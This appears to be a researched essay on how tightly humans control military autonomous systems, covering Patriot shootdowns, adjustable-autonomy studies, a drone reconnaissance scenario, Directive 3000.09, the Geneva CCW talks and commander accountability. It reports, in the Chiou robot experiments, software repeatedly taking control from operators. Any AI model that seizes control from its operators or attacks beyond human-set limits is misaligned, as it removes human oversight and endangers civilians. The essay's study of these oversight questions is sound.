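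Tighter control also created risks. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircrews, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. The rule therefore moved some of the risk from aircrews to the troops Patriot was there to protect. No ballistic missiles needed intercepting after that, so the rule's effect on those troops was never tested.

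Crews can make similar mistakes with less automation. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts how the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody died. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* points to many contributing problems, including stress on the crew and their equipment from an earlier-than-expected attack by Houthi forces in Yemen. The near miss also suggests a limit to Scharre's argument, because people can stop a second mistake only if they have recognised the first.

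### Autonomy and human engagement

Patriot's operators had authority over the system but took little part in its decisions. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that this kind of disengagement increases risk, particularly when people watch passively or when nobody knows who is responsible. They say greater autonomy does not increase risk by itself. They were writing for the National Defense University, a US military institution, but giving their own views.

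One framework has five levels of autonomy, each with its own danger. When AI only assists, people may trust its data too much. When it ranks options, it may narrow people's choices before they have begun to think. When it acts under supervision, the supervisor may stop paying attention. When it chooses and carries out actions within a set mission, responsibility may become unclear. At the highest level, people may lose control of escalation because they exercise judgement only before the action, through design and policy.

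Annett and Giordano also worry about losing "friction", the delays that make commanders stop and think. Friction in this sense is close to Perrow's slack. Their proposed model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), would adjust autonomy to the mission and its risks. It would require human approval when a situation escalates past a set threshold, make the system's outputs easier to understand, and keep a record of decisions.

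The Patriot shootdowns support the emphasis on keeping operators engaged, because a crew with better training, more information and clearer controls might have prevented them even with the same software. But Scharre's comparison shows that autonomy matters too. Nobody controls a HARM or a Harpy after launch, yet the Harpy is more dangerous if it fails because it searches a wider area for much longer. By contrast, the F-16's narrowly limited ground-collision system saves pilots who may be completely disengaged.

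The essay's definition of human involvement also includes authority over a system's design, well before any mission. Good design can lower the error rate, but it can't stop a drone that has already gone wrong and is cut off by enemy jamming. The essay doesn't measure these effects separately. Its advice is most useful for systems that people can still reach, where keeping those people engaged can help them correct errors sooner.

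### Finding weak points in advance

Engineers can look for the moments when engagement is likely to fail before they build a system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the machine as two linked decision cycles. Each observes, makes sense of the situation, decides and acts, perhaps at a very different speed from the other. The analysis has five steps:

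1. Draw the two cycles side by side.
2. Mark every point where information or an instruction passes between them.
3. Check each point against a general list of possible failures.
4. Work out what those failures would look like in the particular system.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One example is an imaginary AI assistant for air traffic controllers. The example draws on a December 2023 case in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the AI recommends a new landing order. The analysis focuses on the moment when the controller reads the recommendation.

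When an AI recommends a landing order, the recommendation might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it quickly enough. These problems could arise because small changes in the data produce large changes in the landing order, or because the AI is working at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. As a result, the controller might accept a recommendation without understanding it (misuse) or start to ignore the AI altogether (disuse). Possible remedies include a warning when conditions approach the AI's limits, better training, and checks for unusual patterns in how often controllers accept its advice.

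In Hawley's account of the Patriot launchers, a person gave the order to make them ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the machine treated it as an order to fire. An analyst using the same steps might have found this problem by marking the point where the order passed from person to machine and asking what would happen in automatic mode. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and the detailed questions that Larwood and colleagues supply are about information passing from the machine to the person. They also give no way to estimate how likely each failure is, and they haven't tested whether their method finds more problems than existing methods do.

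### Mishaps in recent tests

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a California desert airport owned by its maker, General Atomics, which then paused test flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype.

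The crash involved the software that keeps the aircraft flying, so it provides little evidence about how well a CCA can choose targets or manage without a pilot's orders. It does illustrate the risk of shared faults, because any other YFQ-42A with the same autopilot could have made the same miscalculation. Stopping the flights was therefore a sensible precaution. By 21 May, about six weeks later, the company had changed the software and resumed flying.

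In wartime, a six-week pause could make every FQ-42 unavailable for combat. Buying the FQ-44 as well gives the Air Force some protection, as long as the two designs don't have the same fault. It would give less protection if both aircraft used the same mission software, because an error in how it identifies targets could then affect the whole CCA fleet.

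## Changing the coupling during a mission

A pilot who suspects a fault in a CCA's software may want to tighten control partway through a mission. Even without a fault, a drone may need close direction near friendly aircraft, freedom to act alone when an enemy jams its link, and close direction again before a strike.

Engineers call an arrangement "adjustable autonomy" when it lets a person or a machine change how much the machine does alone during a task. The U.S. Air Force's 2019 volume on autonomy uses the term "peer flexibility" for a machine's ability to change its working relationship with people. The F-16's ground-collision system has this ability because it takes control from the pilot and then returns it, while a cruise missile lacks it because its relationship with the person who launched it never changes.

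### Who starts the change

The oldest method is a preset scale of levels of automation, like the one from Endsley's office. Planners decide before take-off which level applies to each task. The level changes when the mission reaches a listed stage or when the operator selects a different level. Everyone can learn the arrangement in advance, but it may fit badly if events depart from the plan. Operators can also lose track of the current level, as in Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown.

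A single level for the whole machine may also be too crude. *Designing by Degree* describes three arrangements for an uncrewed naval vessel. Two used one level throughout, with people delegating either tasks or goals. The third used different levels for different stages of a decision, and experts thought it best matched the available technology, the regulations and the way navies operate. Such a vessel might sort sensor data on its own but need approval to act on it.

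In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the machine may take on a task or offer to do so. A drone that is well placed to jam a radar could offer to do it, or a busy pilot could hand the drone a search task. This arrangement can handle events that planners did not foresee, but the operator and the machine may disagree about who should be in control.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested switching modes mid-task with robots that a person could either steer by hand or send to a point on a map. Software compared the robot's progress with what an expert planner would achieve, and could change the mode if the robot fell behind. In a simulation, 16 people took an average of 374 seconds to finish a course when either the operator or the software could switch modes, and 419 seconds when only the operator could.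 The participants had used the set-up before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The result was different with a real robot. Twelve people used one to search part of a university building for victims, represented by stuffed animals. They took 328 seconds on average when only they could switch modes, 350 when the software could switch too, and 366 when they had to steer by hand throughout. Only the difference between 328 and 366 was statistically significant, but the operators and the software were clearly taking control from each other. When someone drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software treated the detour as poor performance and took over, and the operator took the robot back. Control changed about 15 times per run, compared with nine when only the operator could switch. People also took longer when the software stepped in more often, either because it slowed them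 down or because it stepped in more for people who were already struggling.

A fighter pilot who diverted a drone to look at a suspicious truck could end up in the same dispute, with an enemy nearby.

Coactive design begins by working out who depends on whom for what. If a fighter needs a drone to jam a radar, the pilot must be able to see whether the jammer is working, predict when it will stop and tell the drone to stay longer. Designers build in those exchanges, and either side can then prompt a change in the coupling when the other needs help. The method directly addresses the interdependence that remains when control is loose. But it requires a steady flow of information, which takes up the pilot's attention and which an enemy can jam. Designers may also overlook a dependence until something fails.

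With plays, like those in DARPA's swarm exercises, the operator starts the change by calling a task by name. The Air Force's 2019 volume describes a prototype for defending a base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator only has to specify the type of play and a place, such as surveillance of a particular building. Software then picks a vehicle based on its sensors, fuel and travel time, plans a route that avoids no-fly zones and shows the proposal on a map. A "workbook" beside the map lists the plan's assumptions, such as good visibility. If the operator changes the weather assumption to cloudy, the software may propose a vehicle with a more suitable sensor. The vehicle normally sets off only when the operator agrees. The operator can later pause, cancel or revise the play, or control the vehicle by hand.

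Calling a play is quick, but an operator in a hurry may accept a plan that rests on a wrong assumption. The designers also let operators chain plays and set conditions under which a play starts without further consent. This saves time, but an operator who has forgotten the condition may not understand why a vehicle is suddenly leaving.

### A fighter and its loyal wingman

*Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) compares preset levels, mixed initiative and coactive design in a case where an F-35 attacks air defences while a loyal wingman flies ahead and sends back information about the enemy. It considers how complex the defences are, measured by the number of radars, launchers and command posts, and how fast the situation changes, for example because enemy fighters are arriving.

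They argued that, in theory, preset levels should work best in simple, stable situations, because planners can divide up the work in advance. Coactive design should do better in complex or changing situations, because the pilot and the drone then need constant feedback. They drew on workshops with military officers to rate each method for coordination and cost.

The ratings support only part of the theory. In the simple case, preset levels gave high coordination at medium cost, and mixed initiative gave very high coordination at high cost. When the situation changed quickly, coordination fell to medium with preset levels but stayed high with mixed initiative. Against complex defences, however, coactive design rated only medium for coordination, below both the others, and its only advantage was lower cost.

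Stensrud and colleagues call these ratings preliminary, and nobody flew or simulated the missions, so the ratings are better treated as ideas to test than as grounds for choosing a method. Their suggestion to combine the methods is more persuasive, because the demands on the pilot and the link can change greatly from one moment to the next in a single mission. For instance, they propose using playbooks to make coactive design more predictable.

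### One reconnaissance mission with four changes

Suppose an F-35 pilot and an unarmed drone must find a mobile missile launcher so that a warship can fire at it. The drone begins under close direction because it shares crowded airspace with friendly aircraft. The times and limits in the table are illustrative.

| Time and trigger | Authority that changes hands | What the pilot must know to take control |
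|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes: the drone crosses an agreed line, away from friendly aircraft | The drone chooses its route and points its sensors within a set area | Its position, next move and remaining fuel |
| 45 minutes: jamming has blocked the link for 30 seconds | The drone may also change the search plan and decide when to leave, within the same area | How long it will carry on without contact, and where it will try to reconnect |
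| 60 minutes: the link returns | The pilot takes back the route and the search plan | Any damage, fuel used, what the drone has seen and when, and what it is about to do |
| 65 minutes: the drone reports a possible launcher | The pilot also takes over the sensors and decides what the object is, while the drone keeps itself in the air and avoids collisions | The image itself, the age of the position, what else the object could be and who is near it |

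The change at 45 minutes has to follow a preset rule, because the pilot and drone can't negotiate when the drone receives nothing. This rule is a form of lost-link behaviour, so the pilot has to learn it before take-off. The other methods are more useful when the link works. The search could be a play, and coactive design could supply the list of facts in the last column.

Taking control back at 60 minutes is harder than giving it up. The pilot's information is 15 minutes old, and in that time a drone flying at 500 miles an hour covers 125 miles. An order the pilot sent during the jamming might also arrive late and send the drone to a place that no longer matters. Giving orders an expiry time would prevent this. The drone should also keep to its current plan until the pilot confirms the takeover, so that one of them is always flying it.

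Software can also hide a growing problem from the person who is about to take over. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed round its propeller. The software adds engine power to hold the boat in position. If the display shows only the position, the operator sees no problem until the engine reaches full power. Cowen and Williams call automation that fails suddenly in this way "brittle", and want displays to show that the software is compensating, and how fast the compensation is growing, so that people can step in before the limit. A drone with a damaged wing would need the same kind of warning, or the pilot might take over just as the drone became impossible to fly.

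At 65 minutes, the pilot has to decide about the target rather than let the drone's report stand. Cowen and Williams call this kind of in-the-loop approval "management by consent". Except when there is almost no time, they prefer it because it keeps the operator involved. The pilot has five minutes between regaining the link and judging the target, so consent is practical if that is enough time to catch up.

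### How long it takes to regain control

Much of the research on changing the coupling during operation is about cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an earlier analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a system designed around the average would leave them too little time.

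A jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers about 2,400 feet in 2.72 seconds and more than three miles in 19.79. Even the longer time may be too short for a pilot taking over a drone. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver first deliberately uses the wheel or brake, not the time needed to understand the situation. A driver can also look up and see the road, while the pilot must work out the drone's surroundings from a screen.

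More warning helps only up to a point. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those asked to take over very early may think the request is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need in the circumstances and adding a margin. A drone pilot could have more time than a driver usually gets, if the drone is safe on its current plan. But if several drones regain contact at once, some must wait for the pilot's attention, and the basic fan-out formula leaves out this delay.

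Someone can also regain control at once and still not understand what is happening. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The sensors were working again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The airliner hit the sea less than five minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people aboard.

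### The STAR-SKY pilot study

STAR-SKY is a flight simulator for testing how people and AI can share control during a mission. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale, a French fighter. Participants had to hit ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and no-fly zones while using information from a drone. Control of the participant's own aircraft shifted between the participant and the AI, so the study is more about sharing a cockpit with AI than directing a drone.

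Participants flew with no help, with a simple autopilot they could switch on to control height and heading, and with an AI that recommended letting it take over. If the participant accepted, the AI could fly the aircraft to its next goal.

| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
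| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3 | 4.37 |

The AI did best on every measure, but the ordinary autopilot accounted for most of the fall in missed strikes. Paul and colleagues don't give the number of participants or any tests of statistical significance. Participants flew with no help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and then repeated the sequence. The mission scenario stayed the same and each AI flight came two flights after the one without help, so practice could explain some or even all of the improvement, although Paul and colleagues say this structure managed the effects of practice.

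The higher alertness is encouraging, but the flights lasted only about ten minutes, and the published results don't include any measure of how quickly or how well participants took back control. Paul and colleagues suggest measuring transition warnings and takeovers in future. Their wider design would let the AI take control without the pilot's consent when time is very short, but none of the three conditions tested that.

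### New ways to fail

Adjustable control could let one drone cope with both jamming and crowded airspace, and there is some evidence that it helps operators. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment with a real robot, people were about 10% faster when they could switch modes as they chose than when they steered by hand throughout, and they reported a lower workload.

Every change in coupling can cause confusion about who is in control, and an enemy can cause changes on purpose. If a drone switches to independent action after 30 seconds of jamming and back again when the link returns, an enemy could repeatedly jam it for a minute at a time, and the pilot would have to catch up after each interruption. The drone could wait for a few minutes of steady contact before offering control back, although the pilot would be unable to correct it during the wait. A very short wait may achieve little. The software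 in Chiou and colleagues' experiments had to wait a couple of seconds between its own switches, and it still came into conflict with the operators over control.

The evidence probably best supports having a few coupling changes that crews have practised, most of them started by a person. Letting a machine take control without the pilot's approval makes more sense in a narrow emergency, such as when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, than in a search where the pilot may have a good reason to leave the planned route.

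Keeping the option of close control can also keep the pilot near the danger, as tethering does. A second drone could relay the signals and let the pilot stay farther back, but the enemy could then cut off close control by shooting down the relay.

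## Rules that limit how loose control may be

Rules on the use of force may require close control even where it puts a pilot in more danger. Letting a drone hunt for missile launchers by itself whenever jamming cuts its link might be safer for crews, but the law of war also protects the people near those launchers. Attackers must aim only at military targets and must call off an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians. The law of war has no special rule on autonomy, so governments have written their own policies.

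### Who selects the target

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest public version appears to be *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by who selects the target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

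A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a drone against the four launchers on a certain road has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends it against any launcher of a certain type has left the selection to the drone.

A weapon's category does not depend on how long it operates without human control. A cruise missile that flies for two hours towards a bridge is semi-autonomous, although nobody controls it on the way. The directive therefore allows very loose control over flight but requires much tighter control over the choice of target.

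Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A commander may be able to exercise this judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

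The directive adds one firmer condition, that a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. But the text wouldn't settle a disagreement between two officers about whether drawing a 50-mile search area involves enough judgement.

### Senior review and its exemptions

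Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that testers have allowed for enemy interference, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the surroundings requires a new review, so an update to the mission software of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) might require one.

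Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

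These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The second exemption covers systems like the Phalanx gun and appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode. An exemption therefore does not mean that a weapon is safe for friendly crews. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber capabilities.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Seven years without a case could mean that the review discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, or that the definitions and exemptions made it easy to avoid. Either way, there was little evidence by 2019 of how strict the officials would be.

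Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision had made a vague process usable without adding major limits. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The text in the ETO AGORA collection of AI laws gives the Pentagon 30 days to report and requires a rationale.

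### When the link fails

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with a weak or broken communications link would not select and engage new targets by itself. It could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence.

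This change probably loosens the rules less than it appears to. A drone built to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so the current text requires it to go through the senior review. The old sentence applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, and in 2012, too, senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon that did the same thing. The Pentagon has replaced an explicit instruction to designers about one particular failure with a general duty to reduce unintended attacks, including those that result from jamming, to "acceptable levels".

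The table applies the 2023 text to a CCA that has lost contact with its pilot, assuming the aircraft has no other autonomous weapon mode.

| What the CCA does alone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy radars and jams them | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Continues to a launcher that the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds a different launcher and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless an official waives it |

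The 2012 text gave electronic attack as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so jamming is the easiest case. It may also be the task for which a crewed fighter most needs the CCA to carry on alone. Jamming can still hurt people, for instance by blinding a civilian airport's radar, so planners have reason to limit its frequencies and area.

In the second case, losing the link doesn't change the weapon's category, because a person has already selected the target. But the target may move. If the launcher drives away and the CCA finds a similar one two miles off, it has to determine whether this is the same vehicle. If it attacks a different one, it has made a new selection. Even if the launcher stays put, an ambulance may have parked beside it since the pilot chose the target. Without the link, the CCA can't consult anyone, so it has to end an attack it can't finish within its limits.

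The directive doesn't forbid the third case, but calling the attack self-defence wouldn't exempt it. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles requires an operator who can step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and an operator whose link has failed can't do that.

The Air Force has promised that people will decide on every CCA weapon release, which is stricter than the directive. The wargame report's call for CCAs to attack some validated targets without a person in the loop would be harder to reconcile with that promise than with the directive. Such an attack resembles the second case if "validated" refers to particular launchers, but it is the third if the word refers to a type of launcher.

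### A rewrite that is overdue

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

The Pentagon has moved faster on the organisation that will use the weapons. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

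Congress may tighten the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law. The bill would also require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene in or end an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. Taken literally, the requirement for a way to intervene in or end an attack would rule out a CCA that attacks new targets while out of contact, unless a preset limit such as a timer counts. Liang considered the bill's passage through Congress uncertain.

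The House version deals with tightly coupled software. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that helps people plan attacks, such as the Maven Smart System. The House bill would extend it to software for planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst called this a "big change." The extension would make sense, because a bad recommendation that a hurried officer approves can kill the same people as a bad choice by a drone.

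Anthropic, which supplies the Claude AI models, has also tried to set a limit. In early 2026 it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum then ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict government use of their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so the dispute is partly about whether a supplier or the government should set the limit.

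### Britain, China and the UN talks

Britain's policy resembles the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance. The second option is loose coupling, so British policy would not automatically rule out a drone that chose targets while out of contact.

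China has proposed a narrow ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described these as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a CCA that its pilot can recall when the jamming ends. The paper is a diplomatic position and shows little about the rules that Chinese forces follow.

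International talks have not produced firmer rules. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva for a review conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

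*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of talks. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 the delegates had removed both. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

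Løvold favours a treaty and is describing closed meetings, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). For now, the conference has put no new limit on how loosely a state may control its weapons.

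### Can a commander answer for the machine's choice?

Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to attack missile radars anywhere in a 50-mile-wide area for one hour. Jamming cuts the drone's communications link. The software mistakes an airport's radar for an enemy one, and the attack kills eight civilians. The commander set the goal and the limits but did not choose that radar as a target.

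The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a choice made by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may not have been able to foresee it, the commander couldn't control it, and punishing a machine is pointless. The legal doctrine of command responsibility also fits poorly, because a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. The doctrine makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

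The military lawyer Michael Schmitt and others reply that the commander's decision is enough. The commander chooses which weapon to launch, where, and with what limits, and a court can judge that choice much as it would judge an order to fire artillery. Directive 3000.09 rests on the same idea. It requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, and states that Defense Department personnel remain responsible for how they use AI.

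This reply works well when the commander chose badly. If the map showed an airport inside the search area, sending the drone there may have been reckless, whatever the software did next. The reply works less well if the commander drew the area carefully and had good test results, but the drone had a fault that nobody knew about. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court would probably acquit the commander. The state might still have to pay compensation, but no individual would be held responsible for the deaths.

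That can happen with closer control too. US Central Command saw no grounds to discipline anyone over the Patriot missile that killed Lt. White, although people had given the orders. Looser control probably makes such outcomes more common, because more of the choices come after the last human decision.

How much a commander can reasonably answer for therefore depends on the limits. A commander who approves an attack on one launcher within ten minutes is judging a known object in a known place, while one who approves attacks on any launcher within 50 miles for eight hours is vouching for how software will behave in situations nobody has seen. The records in the Senate bill would help investigators tell a careless order from a software fault, if the drone returned or transmitted them.
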